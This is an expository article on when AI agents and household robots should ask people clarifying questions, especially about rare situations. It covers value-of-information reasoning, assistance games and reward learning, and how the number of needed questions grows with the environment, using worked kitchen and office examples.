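# When learning agents should ask clarifying questions about rare situations

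## The decision to ask, and why rare situations make it difficult

A clarifying question is an artificial agent's request to a person for information about what the person wants or what the agent should do. The agent might be a household robot, a program that books flights, or a language model that writes code. Its instructions nearly always leave something out. A person can usually supply the missing part, but only by stopping to read and answer, so the agent has to weigh the nuisance of asking against the damage it might do without the answer. Decision theory has had a rule for this trade-off since the 1960s, and much current work on agents that ask questions applies some version of it. The rule works well for a situation the agent is already in. For rare situations, meaning those with a small chance of arising in any one period of the agent's work, it produces decisions that are individually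 correct but unsatisfactory when taken together.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, given what it has observed. Choosing a good policy requires a standard of what is good, usually a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The reward function for chess is easy to write down. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), assigns 1 to every winning state of the board, −1 to every losing state and 0 to everything else. Protecting the queen matters only to the extent that it helps the agent win. There is no such list of scores for a kitchen or an office. The number of possible states may be infinite, and a person could never finish scoring them all.

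In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the podcast TalkRL that this method treats a handwritten reward function as an exact specification of the right behaviour in every possible situation. No designer has checked every situation, and the unchecked ones are presumably mostly rare, since designers think of the common cases first.

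Alternatively, the agent can stay unsure about what the person wants. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each reward function the person might have, and chooses the action with the best expected score under that belief. When the person says something, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that reward function would have said it, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) approximates this update for assistants built on language models, where the candidates are short written descriptions of what the user might mean. An answer to a clarifying question is the same kind of evidence, except that the agent chose to request it.

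### What a question costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several software agents. It assigns separate penalties for interrupting the person with a question, for the time the person spends answering it, and for each period the task stays unfinished. The delay penalty is larger for urgent tasks. An agent that finds the answer in old records before the person gets to the question can withdraw it, which avoids the answering penalty but not the interruption penalty. Delay depends more on the person's schedule than on the question. Someone who is free in one period out of ten will take ten periods on average to reach a question, even if it is trivial and nothing else is in the queue.

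Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also count the effort of reading a question, and they measure the burden of receiving a wrong action on the same scale. The agent needs a common scale because it has to subtract the burden of asking from the benefit. The source of these values is a weak point of the whole approach. The user sets them in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, while Wang and colleagues take them as given in their model.

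### The value of an answer

The rule is to ask when the value of information exceeds the cost of the question. Value of information means how much better the agent expects to do if it hears the answer before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961 and Howard's of 1966, set out the calculation for language-model agents. Write $b(\theta)$ for the probability that the agent's belief $b$ gives to one possibility $\theta$ about what the person wants, and $U(\theta,a)$ for how good action $a$ is if $\theta$ is true. An agent that acts at once can expect

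$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If it asks question $q$ instead, it will hear some answer $y$, move to an updated belief $b_y$, and pick the best action for that belief. It does not yet know which answer it will hear, so it averages over them:

$$V_{\text{post}}(b,q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y), \qquad \text{VoI}(q) = V_{\text{post}}(b,q) - V(b).$$

For each question it could ask, the agent subtracts the penalty $c$ for asking from the value of the answer. It asks the question with the largest positive result, or acts if no result is positive. Here $b$ reflects the ambiguity of the request, $U$ the stakes, and $c$ the person's effort. Before $c$ is subtracted, the value of an answer is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer. The value is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard.

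Suppose a robot tidying an office finds a paper cup, which is rubbish with probability 0.9. Discarding a cup that someone wanted incurs a loss of 10, and keeping rubbish incurs a loss of 1.

| Action | Cost if the cup is rubbish (0.9) | Cost if someone wants it (0.1) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discard | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the robot doesn't ask, it keeps the cup, with an expected loss of 0.9. A perfect answer would let it discard rubbish and keep wanted cups, reducing the loss to 0. That answer is therefore worth 0.9, and the robot should ask if asking adds a loss of less than 0.9. If the person's answer is right only nine times in ten, the robot will still follow it, but mistakes cause an expected loss of 0.19, so the answer is worth 0.71.

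The robot gains most from asking about the cup when keeping and discarding it are equally bad, which happens when the probability of rubbish is 10/11, or about 0.91. The robot is already fairly confident at that point, but wrongly discarding the cup would be much worse than wrongly keeping it. At a probability of 0.5 the robot is completely undecided, yet keeping the cup has an expected loss of only 0.5, so a perfect answer is worth only 0.5. A robot that asked only when its confidence fell below 80% would therefore ask at 0.5 and stay silent at 0.9, where an answer is worth more. Choosing questions by information gain (the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty, whether or not the drop changes what it does) would also favour asking at 0.5. Dong and colleagues object to confidence thresholds for a related reason, which is that designers have to retune them for every task and every penalty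 for asking.

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people ask in this way, using a model based on expected regret, the average amount by which one's best available action falls short of what full information would allow. This equals the value of a perfect answer, so for the cup it is 0.9. In one experiment, 120 participants rated how likely they would be to act or to ask after an instruction such as fetching a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In some versions a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Any doubt about the instruction raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a scale of 100, and more serious mistakes raised it by about 4. Further doubt, such as from a third cabinet, did not raise it more, although a blind guess fails more often among three cabinets than among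 two. People seem to respond to the right quantities, but less precisely than the rule prescribes, at least in imagined scenarios.

### The same question before the cup turns up

When the robot asks about the cup in front of it, it is asking on demand, which means asking about a situation only once it has arisen or become likely. The robot could instead ask in advance, before anyone knows whether the situation will arise. Suppose it considers its question in the morning, before it has found any cup, and the chance of finding one that day is 1 in 100. On 99 days out of 100 the answer changes nothing, so the value of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, even though the stakes and the robot's doubt about the cup are the same. If a question carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot should wait to ask until it is holding the cup.

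Suppose the robot faces a thousand situations like this one, each with its own question and its own 1-in-100 chance of happening. On an average day ten of them happen, and a robot that never asks expects to lose 9 in total. Asking all thousand questions in the morning would lose it 50, so the rule is right to reject each question in advance. But the robot still expects to lose 9, which is 180 times the loss from asking a single question.

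The decision to ask is harder when some rare situations have much higher stakes than others. The candidate question set, which is all the questions the robot could ask, may include one about a situation that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and an expected loss of 5,000 if the robot acts without an answer. Getting the answer in advance is worth 0.5, ten times the loss from asking. The robot therefore can't ignore rare situations as a group. It has to find the few that matter, which takes computation even when it takes none of the person's time. The decision also depends heavily on the probability estimate. If the robot estimates the chance at 1 in a million, the value of an answer drops to 0.005 and the robot should not ask. Events this rare provide almost no data for deciding between the two estimates.

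A question whose answer covers many situations would help a great deal. If one answer could settle all thousand ordinary cases, it would be worth 9 in advance. But a broad question takes longer to answer, and people's general statements about what they want tend to have exceptions they have not thought of.

The other obvious remedy is to wait and ask when the situation arises. Van Roy argues that agents should learn about reward as decisions come up, because in complex environments nobody can gather enough data beforehand. He gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter. Van Roy suggests the story could have ended well if the genie had checked before doing much damage, by asking "are you really sure? even food?" Waiting spares people questions about situations that never happen, but it requires the agent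 to recognize the situation when it arises and someone to be available to answer.

### Whether, what and when

With the value-of-information rule, an agent can decide whether to ask, what to ask, and when in a single calculation. Research projects tend to focus on one of these decisions, and a method that works well for one may help little with the others.

Whether an agent should ask depends on the penalty for asking and on how much the agent already knows. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, trained a program to answer questions about films, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Before answering, it could ask its teacher one question, for a penalty that the researchers varied between 0 and 2 to represent the teacher's patience. A penalty of 2 equals the most that asking could gain, which is the difference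 in reward between a wrong answer and a right one. The program learned when to ask by trial and error, without a value-of-information formula, but it behaved much as the formula would predict. Programs with gaps in their knowledge asked less as the penalty rose, and programs with all the relevant facts stopped asking at lower penalties than the others did.

Asking also has to be better than acting and letting the person correct the result, an option the cup example left out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include corrections in their calculation, and asking first often has no benefit for their assistant when the loss from a correction is small. Suppose the person can tell the robot to throw out a kept cup, which reduces the loss from 1 to 0.2. The expected loss from keeping the cup is now 0.18, so a question with a loss of 0.3 is no longer worth asking. Corrections help here because the robot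 can still throw out a cup it has kept. It can't recover a cup that has been incinerated, so the case for asking before irreversible actions like this is as strong as before.

An agent should ask about the gaps in its knowledge that affect its choice. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot choosing between two policies for collecting food. Both policies collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so asking about either item would not help the robot choose, however little it knows about them. It needs to learn only about the apple and the corn. Common methods try to learn the whole reward function equally well, so they would ask about all four items roughly equally often.

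Timing matters even for an agent that is certain to need an answer. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person can reply while the agent gets on with the rest. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer next depends on everything in the queue, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal. In 864 simulated cases of three or four tasks each, their policy, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, cut costs by 18 to 31% on average against three standard rules for when to ask. But every task in that model needs its missing information. An agent asking about a rare situation may never need the answer, which is a reason to wait even though asking early can reduce delay.

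## A kitchen robot that asks about worms only when it finds them

An agent can put off a question only if it can still ask after it starts work. Many systems that learn what people want collect all their answers before they act, so a robot would have to ask about worms in the apples before it had looked at any apples, or not at all. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which Rohin Shah and his co-authors presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2020, argues for agents that can ask at any point while they work. In one of its kitchen examples, a robot may find worms in the apples it is cooking with, and it does not know how the person wants them disposed of.

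### Two players and one reward function

Shah told TalkRL that the idea did not originate with his paper, which set out to explain why he liked two earlier models so much. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an assistant that watches a person pursue one goal from a known list, such as the dishes they might cook or the folders they might open. The assistant sees everything the person does, but not which goal they chose. It treats the person as part of its environment and models their behavior as a fixed rule that gives the probability of each possible next action.

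*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second player who makes their own decisions. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers someone's reward function by watching them act, and assumes they act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a watching robot very little. The ordinary method doesn't account for a better teacher, who would show the robot where the spare coffee is, or a better learner, which would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

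Researchers now usually call the two-player model an assistance game. Formally it is a list of components,

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Each reward parameter $\theta$ in the set $\Theta$ stands for one thing the human might want, and $r(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ is the reward both players receive if $\theta$ is the true parameter. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and parameter, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The game starts with a state and a $\theta$ drawn from $P_0$. The human sees $\theta$, but the robot knows only how likely each value was. At each step after that, both players see the state, act, and see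 what the other did.

Suppose $\theta$ has two values, one for a person who wants wormy apples in the rubbish and one for a person who wants them in the compost. The state records where the apples are, whether the robot has looked at them and what it last asked. The robot's actions include rolling out dough, throwing away an apple and asking a question. The reward is high for a finished pie, and lower if an apple ends up in the wrong place or the robot has interrupted the person.

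This reward function gives the robot no reward for learning, so the robot asks only when it expects the answer to improve its later actions. It also keeps its own role separate from the person's wants. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get them coffee but does not start wanting coffee itself.

### The robot's part as a single decision problem

A two-player game is awkward to solve because each player's best action depends on what the other will do. Researchers usually convert the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state of the world. In the conversion Shah described on TalkRL, the parameter $\theta$ becomes a hidden part of the state, and the person's behaviour becomes part of how the world changes.

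Write $\pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)$ for the probability that a person who wants $\theta$ does $a^H$ in state $s$. After the person does $a^H$, Bayes' rule turns the robot's belief $b$ into

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta).$$

The best the robot can expect from state $s$ with belief $b$ is then

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a^R} \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\Big[r(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,V(s',b')\Big].$$

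A question is an action $a^R$ that leaves the apples where they are and adds "the robot has just asked about worms" to the state. The person's next action is then an answer, whose probability depends on $\theta$. The robot maximizes over questions and physical actions together, so it compares asking now with rolling out dough now and asking later. When the robot has one chance to ask and then one decision to make, this equation reduces to the value-of-information rule.

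The conversion still works when the person is a strategic player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every such game has a matching POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, and that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history. They assume a coordinator who gives both players their policies before the game starts, though they concede that nobody can program a person that way.

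### Reward learning as a restricted game

Reward learning splits the robot's job between two modules. One interacts with the person, such as by asking questions, and assigns a probability to each reward function. The other uses those probabilities to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Shah and his co-authors show that this is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, in which the robot does all its communicating in the first phase and all its work in the second.

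The equivalence holds because the robot learns nothing about $\theta$ in the second phase, so its belief stays fixed and it can average the possible reward functions once and plan for the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that makes office supplies for someone whose preference for paperclips over staples, $\theta$, could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot works alone and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples should act as though $\theta$ were 1/6, the middle of that range. Ninety staples are then worth 75 and the mixed batch 50, so the robot makes staples.

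In the same example, the person can do better by considering what the robot will infer. Someone with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples, so making two staples is worth 0.02 more to them than making one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, while a robot that sees one of each will make the mixed batch, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the robot's batch. A person who understands the robot will sometimes volunteer the information it needs, so it doesn't have to ask.

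Planning with the average reward function fails when the robot could learn more while it works. In the example Shah gave TalkRL, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so a robot in an assistance game can make the crust, wait until Alice comes home, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie. Suppose the fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward function gives every pie a score of 1/3, so a robot that plans with it has no reason to wait. Waiting to ask Alice is worth 1, minus the penalties for waiting and asking. A reward learner can't represent that plan, because its second module cannot choose to ask.

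Shah said that the comparison concerns what a finished system does, and that developers could use human feedback to train either kind of system. His criticism therefore applies to systems that decide what people want and then stop learning about it, not to training on human feedback.

### What each robot does about the worms

Suppose one batch of apples in five has worms, and the person is equally likely to want wormy apples in the rubbish or the compost. Putting them in the wrong place incurs a loss of 1, and asking a question incurs a loss of 0.15.

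The two-phase reward learner has to decide whether to ask before it looks at the apples. Asking always loses 0.15. If it doesn't ask, it will have to guess in one kitchen out of five and will guess wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10. So it doesn't ask, and it puts the apples in the wrong place in one kitchen out of ten.

We can find the assistance robot's best plan by working backwards. Once it is holding a wormy apple, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5 and asking has a loss of 0.15, so it should ask. Before it looks at the apples, the chance of worms is 0.2, so waiting to ask has an expected loss of only 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which is better than asking straight away. The robot therefore picks up the apples without asking anything and bakes the pie if they are clean. If they have worms, it asks where they should go, puts them there and then bakes.

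The size of the gap between the robots depends on how annoying the question is:

| Loss from a question | Ask before looking | Never ask | Ask on finding worms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

When asking carries a loss of 0.05, the reward learner asks everybody, although the question is unnecessary in four out of five kitchens. Neither robot asks when the loss is 0.60, because guessing is better even for a robot holding the wormy apple.

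The standard way to compute an optimal policy is to work backwards from the last decision, which takes a few lines of arithmetic when there are only two decisions. Shah told TalkRL that the reasoning in the 2020 paper was to write down the mathematics and then consider agents that are optimal for it, without worrying about how anyone would build one. The paper's kitchen examples are therefore best read as evidence about which behaviour is optimal. They don't establish that a real robot would learn to behave this way or that people would prefer it.

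Shah's argument that reward learners ask irrelevant questions seems weaker than the rest of his case. He imagined a household robot that asks when its owner likes to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens landed from Mars. All three answers would tell it something about the reward function. The robot can only know that the last one will never matter by predicting which situations it will meet. In reward learning, that knowledge belongs to the module that acts, but designers can share it with the module that asks. The robot that chose between two food-collecting policies and ignored the cherry and the pear was a reward learner, and it picked its questions by looking at the policies it might follow. A two-phase robot built the same way would also skip the question about aliens. But it couldn't postpone the question until a landing looked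 likely, as Shah's assistance robot does.

### When asking in advance is still better

Worms in a fifth of all batches are fairly common. Consider a situation with a probability of 0.001 on any given day, and a robot that will work in the kitchen for 30 days. If the days are independent, the probability that the situation arises at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^{30} \approx 0.0296.$$

Let $c$ be the cost of asking the question. A robot that asks in advance pays $c$ whatever happens. A robot that asks on demand pays only if the situation arises, but then it may pay more, because the answer may come late. The pie has to wait, or the robot has to do something with the apples before it hears back. Call the loss from a late answer $D$. Asking on demand then costs $P(c + D)$ on average. The robot pays this at most once, since it keeps the answer for any later occurrence. Asking in advance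 is cheaper when

$$c < P(c + D), \quad\text{that is,}\quad D > \frac{1-P}{P}\,c \approx 33c.$$

If the question takes a minute of the person's time, the robot should ask it in advance only when a late answer would do at least as much harm as wasting about 33 minutes of that time.

The robot could also choose never to ask. If $L$ is the loss from acting without an answer, the expected loss from never asking is $PL$, so asking in advance is worthwhile only if $L$ is also greater than $c/P$, or about 34$c$. An advance question isn't justified when a late answer would be a disaster but a guess would be harmless.

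The threshold of 33 depends heavily on the period. Over a year, $P$ rises to about 0.31, and asking in advance is better once $D$ exceeds 2.3$c$. At 693 days, $P$ reaches one half and the threshold falls to $c$. The right period is however long the answer will stay useful, which may be much shorter than the robot's working life. People move house, get a compost heap or change their minds. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the person's preference change from one round to the next for this kind of reason. If preferences change often, the robot should ask fewer questions in advance.

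An early warning changes the comparison more than any of this. Suppose a sign always appears before the situation, early enough for the robot to get an answer, and half of these signs are false alarms. The robot will see a sign with probability $2P$, or about 0.059. If it asks whenever it sees one, its expected loss is 0.059$c$ and the answer never comes late. That loss is always lower than the loss from asking on the first day, however bad a late answer would be, and it is lower than the expected loss from waiting for the situation itself whenever $D$ is greater than $c$. Shah's rule about the Martians has the same form.

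A robot that waits may also learn the answer without asking, because an agent in an assistance game learns from what people do as well as from what they tell it. In another of Shah's examples, a robot sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl. A kitchen robot might likewise see its owner scrape a bad apple into the compost. If it learned the answer this way half the time before needing it, the average cost of asking on demand would halve, and the threshold for asking in advance would roughly double to 67$c$.

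### A reward learner that keeps asking

Many of these advantages come from being able to ask during the work. A reward learner could do that too if it alternated between its two modules, with perhaps ten steps of learning followed by ten steps of acting. Shah and his co-authors considered this version, which people had often suggested to them, but Shah said on TalkRL that it doesn't work because the modules still don't communicate with each other.

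With cycles of ten steps, a robot that finds a worm on its third step of acting must wait seven more steps before it can ask. Its acting module plans as if no further answers will come, so the robot throws the apple wherever the average reward function rates highest. By the time the next learning phase starts, an answer can no longer change where that apple goes.

Shorter cycles help a great deal, though. Suppose the robot uses the value-of-information rule at every step to decide whether any question is worth asking, and otherwise acts on its current average. On the figures above, it won't ask about worms before it finds one. When it finds a worm and the person is in the kitchen, it will ask, as the assistance robot does. In the worm problem with someone always available, this robot does as well as the optimal one. The 2020 argument is therefore narrower than the title suggests. It is a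 strong argument against reward learning that stops asking, but a much weaker one against reward learning that keeps asking and checks often.

The two robots behave differently when Alice isn't there to ask. In the pie example, both start with the crust, since every pie needs one. If Alice is still an hour away when the crust is ready, the robot that acts on its average reward estimate guesses the filling and is right one time in three. The assistance robot waits, because its plan includes the answer Alice will give. If waiting and asking reduce the reward by 0.15, its expected reward is 0.85, compared with 0.33 for the other robot.

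Planning for future answers can also affect when a robot discovers a problem. Suppose, with the same worm figures, that the person leaves for work at nine and the robot bakes at noon. If the robot first looks at the apples at noon, nobody is there to ask, and guessing has an expected loss of 0.10. Looking at eight might add a loss of 0.02 from extra handling, and asking about any worms before the person leaves would add another 0.03, for a total of 0.05. A robot that plans ahead therefore checks the apples early, while one that merely asks when a question is worth asking has no reason to look until it needs them, even though it would ask the same question if it happened to look earlier.

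A third case is choosing a holding action. If the robot finds the worms at night, it can leave the apples on the counter until morning, which has a small downside but commits it to nothing. An acting module that plans as if no further answers will come gains nothing from the delay, so it disposes of the apples immediately. Designers can patch this with a rule such as "when unsure, do nothing irreversible", but they have to think of each rule themselves, and the early check of the apples shows how easy it would be to miss one.

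### What the waiting robot depends on

This assumes that the robot's model already contains worms. A robot whose model has only whole apples and sliced apples will bake the worms into the pie. It gives zero probability to any reward function that depends on worms, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so no evidence will lead it to ask about them. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves a similar result for a robot that follows a person's orders. If its model of their preferences omits something they care about, there is always some chance that it will act against their interests, however long it learns. Asking a fixed list of questions in advance would not help, since the list would not mention worms. An open question such as "is there anything I should watch out for?" might help if the person thought of worms.

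The person also has to be reachable, and $D$ should reflect how often they are not. Suppose a late answer does no harm when the person is at home, and they are away one time in ten. Then $D$ is a tenth of the loss from a late answer when they are away, and that loss has to exceed about 330$c$ for asking in advance to make sense. If they are away half the time, 66$c$ is enough. Averaging this way makes $D$ too low for situations that are more likely to arise when the person is out. For example, a robot is most likely to face a stranger at the door when its owner isn't there to answer it.

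Even a prompt answer is useful only if the robot interprets it correctly, which requires an accurate $\pi^H$. Someone who says "get rid of them" may want the worms put in the compost. Hadfield-Menell studied games in which the person's actions serve only as signals to the robot. Well-matched players can learn as fast as possible in these games, but the pair can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals by a different scheme from the person's. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes part of this requirement by allowing for a person who makes mistakes, as long as the robot knows how the chance of each action depends on how good that action is.

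Computation is the remaining obstacle. Shah told TalkRL that an optimal agent has to keep a probability for every reward function the person might have and update all of them as it learns, which quickly becomes infeasible. Fern and colleagues proved that solving even their simpler model is PSPACE-complete in a world without randomness, so there is almost certainly no fast general solution. They pointed out that the hard cases in their proof are unusual ones where the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. They also showed that a short-sighted assistant does nearly as well as one that knows the goal, but only for a restricted class of problems in which the assistant's help can never make things worse. That class excludes a robot that might put wormy apples in the wrong place.

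Malik and colleagues made the full two-player game easier to solve. In their cooking example, a person and a robot each add bread, meat, tomato or nothing at every step, and only the person knows whether they are making a sandwich or soup. The older conversion to a POMDP had the planner choose a robot action together with a complete rule for what the person would do under each recipe. With four actions each, that gives $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ combinations for two recipes and about 4.2 million for ten. Malik and colleagues noticed that each plan already specifies how the robot will respond to each of the person's actions, so the planner can compute the person's best action directly and choose among only the robot's four. This made exact planning several orders of magnitude faster.

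They also adapted an approximate method, point-based value iteration, which plans only for a sample of the beliefs the robot might hold. The method finds these beliefs by simulating random runs of the game, which can easily miss rare situations. If a situation has a 0.001 chance of occurring each day, there is a 37% chance that it never occurs in a thousand simulated days. A robot that asks on demand can partly make up for such a miss by planning again when the situation arises. The robot can ask in advance, or check the apples early, only if its planning already covered the situation.

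Guarantees about learning can also hold for an assistant that mishandles rare situations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe their algorithms as the first provably efficient ones for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. They judge an assistant by its assistance regret, which is how much less total reward it and the person earned than the best pair of policies in hindsight would have. In their model, the reward in each round lies between 0 and 1, so mishandling a situation that arises once in a thousand rounds adds at most 1 to the regret over those rounds, and the assistant can still score well overall.

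Most assistance games that researchers have studied are far simpler than a real kitchen. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own environment has around $10^{400}$.

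## How the number of possible questions grows with the environment

Even a fairly small environment can have $10^{400}$ possible goals. That is the number of ways to fill 400 positions when each can hold any of ten kinds of block, and each added position multiplies it by ten. As a robot's surroundings become more complicated, the number of situations it could ask about grows in the same way. The number of questions it needs to ask can grow much more slowly, but only if one answer can settle many situations.

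### Counting situations and counting questions

Suppose the office-tidying robot describes every object by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is paper, whether it is dirty and whether it is on someone's desk. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible situations, so 20 features give 1,048,576. A person who spent a minute on each, working eight hours a day with no days off, would need about six years.

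There are even more possible questions, because a question can leave features out. "Should I throw away dirty paper?" covers every object with those two features, whatever the other 18 are. Each feature can be present, absent or unmentioned, so there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible questions. Choosing from this larger set takes more computation, but it may save the person time, since the question about dirty paper could replace 262,144 narrower ones.

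How many answers the robot needs depends on how the features combine. Let $x_i$ be 1 if an object has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the loss from throwing the object away is

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i.$$

The robot then has 20 unknown weights to learn, and 20 questions are enough if each answer is an exact number. Real preferences often depend on combinations of features. Someone may be happy to lose an old printout or a page of handwriting, but not an old printout with their handwritten corrections on it. Giving every pair of features its own weight adds 190 unknowns, for a total of 210.

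| Features | Situations | Questions if features simply add up | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 55 | 175 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 40 | 820 | 10,700 |

Doubling the number of features squares the number of situations, but it only doubles the number of questions if features don't interact, and roughly quadruples it if pairs of features can interact. If any number of features can interact, the robot has 1,048,575 weights to learn, so writing the problem as a sum reduces the number of questions by only one.

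Waiting also reduces the number of questions. If 1,000 independent situations each have a 0.0296 chance of arising during the robot's 30 days of work, about 30 will arise, so a robot that asks only about situations that arise will ask about 30 questions instead of 1,000. But the number of questions still grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. With 10,000 such situations, the robot would ask about 300.

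Combinations of features are a little different, because each object has exactly one combination. Suppose the robot makes 300 decisions in those 30 days, each about an object that is equally likely to have any combination. With 5 features, it will almost certainly meet all 32 combinations and then have nothing left to ask. With 10 features, it will meet about 260 of the 1,024. With 20 features, nearly every object will be new, so a robot that treats each combination separately will ask about nearly everything it picks up. Real offices are more repetitive, but how rare a situation is still depends partly on how finely the robot describes it. A paper cup is common, but a half-full paper cup with writing on it, on the desk by the window, may turn up once.

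### Learners that may not guess

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, analysed how often a learner has to ask when it must not make mistakes. The learner receives inputs one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, it must either give an answer within $\epsilon$ of the truth or output "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if any answer is wrong, and the probability of failure must stay below $\delta$. Li and colleagues judged a learner by the largest number of times it could output "I don't know".

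This is close to asking on demand, since the environment determines which situations come up and the robot asks only when it can't work out the answer. The bounds hold for any sequence of inputs, so they don't depend on how rare each situation is.

A learner that only memorizes answers can't use an answer about one input to predict the answer for another. It asks once about each distinct input, so the number of questions is bounded by the number of inputs, $|X|$. With 20 yes-or-no features, $|X|$ is over a million.

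If the learner starts with a finite list $H$ of rules, one of which is correct, it can keep all the rules that fit the answers so far and ask only when they disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most $|H|-1$ questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one regular who always starts a fight, unless a particular peacemaker is also there. With 20 regulars, over a million different groups could turn up on a given night, but there are only 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner will be unsure at most 379 times. This bound is useful only when the list of rules is short. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to sort the robot's objects into rubbish and things to keep, and a list of all of them would make the bound too large to be useful.

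For a linear function of $d$ numbers, with exact answers, the bound is $d$. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly crosses a network. Three numbers describe each link, and the link's cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. On its first trip, the agent learns that a link described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1. It can work out by subtraction that [0, 1, 1] costs 2. It can't work out the cost of [0, 0, 1], so it tries a route with that link, finds that the link costs 0, and can then calculate every other cost. An agent that guessed the weights might have concluded that its first route, which costs 13, was the best and never found the one that costs 12.

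The same argument supports the counts of 20 and 210 for the tidying robot. The robot has to ask only when a new object's loss isn't a combination of losses it already knows, which can happen at most once per weight. But people rarely answer in exact numbers, and when answers are noisy, the bound rises to about $d^3/\epsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from 20 weights to 210 multiplies the bound for exact answers by about 10 and the bound for noisy answers by nearly 1,200. Even one inconsistent preference can take many questions. The simple averaging method that Li and colleagues describe uses 185 answers to estimate how often someone wants a certain kind of cup kept, to within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence.

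Rules that are easy to state can also require a great many questions. Suppose the person wants to keep an object only if it has every feature on some list, and the robot must work out the list. If the robot is allowed to make mistakes, it can treat an object as rubbish whenever it is unsure, and with 20 features it will make at most 21 mistakes. But a robot that must never be wrong may need a number of questions that grows like $2^{n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

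Suppose the 20 features form ten pairs, and the list and every object the robot finds each have exactly one feature from each pair. There are 1,024 such objects, and the person wants only one of them. Each time the person says "that's rubbish", the robot eliminates only one possible list, so it may have to ask 1,023 times.

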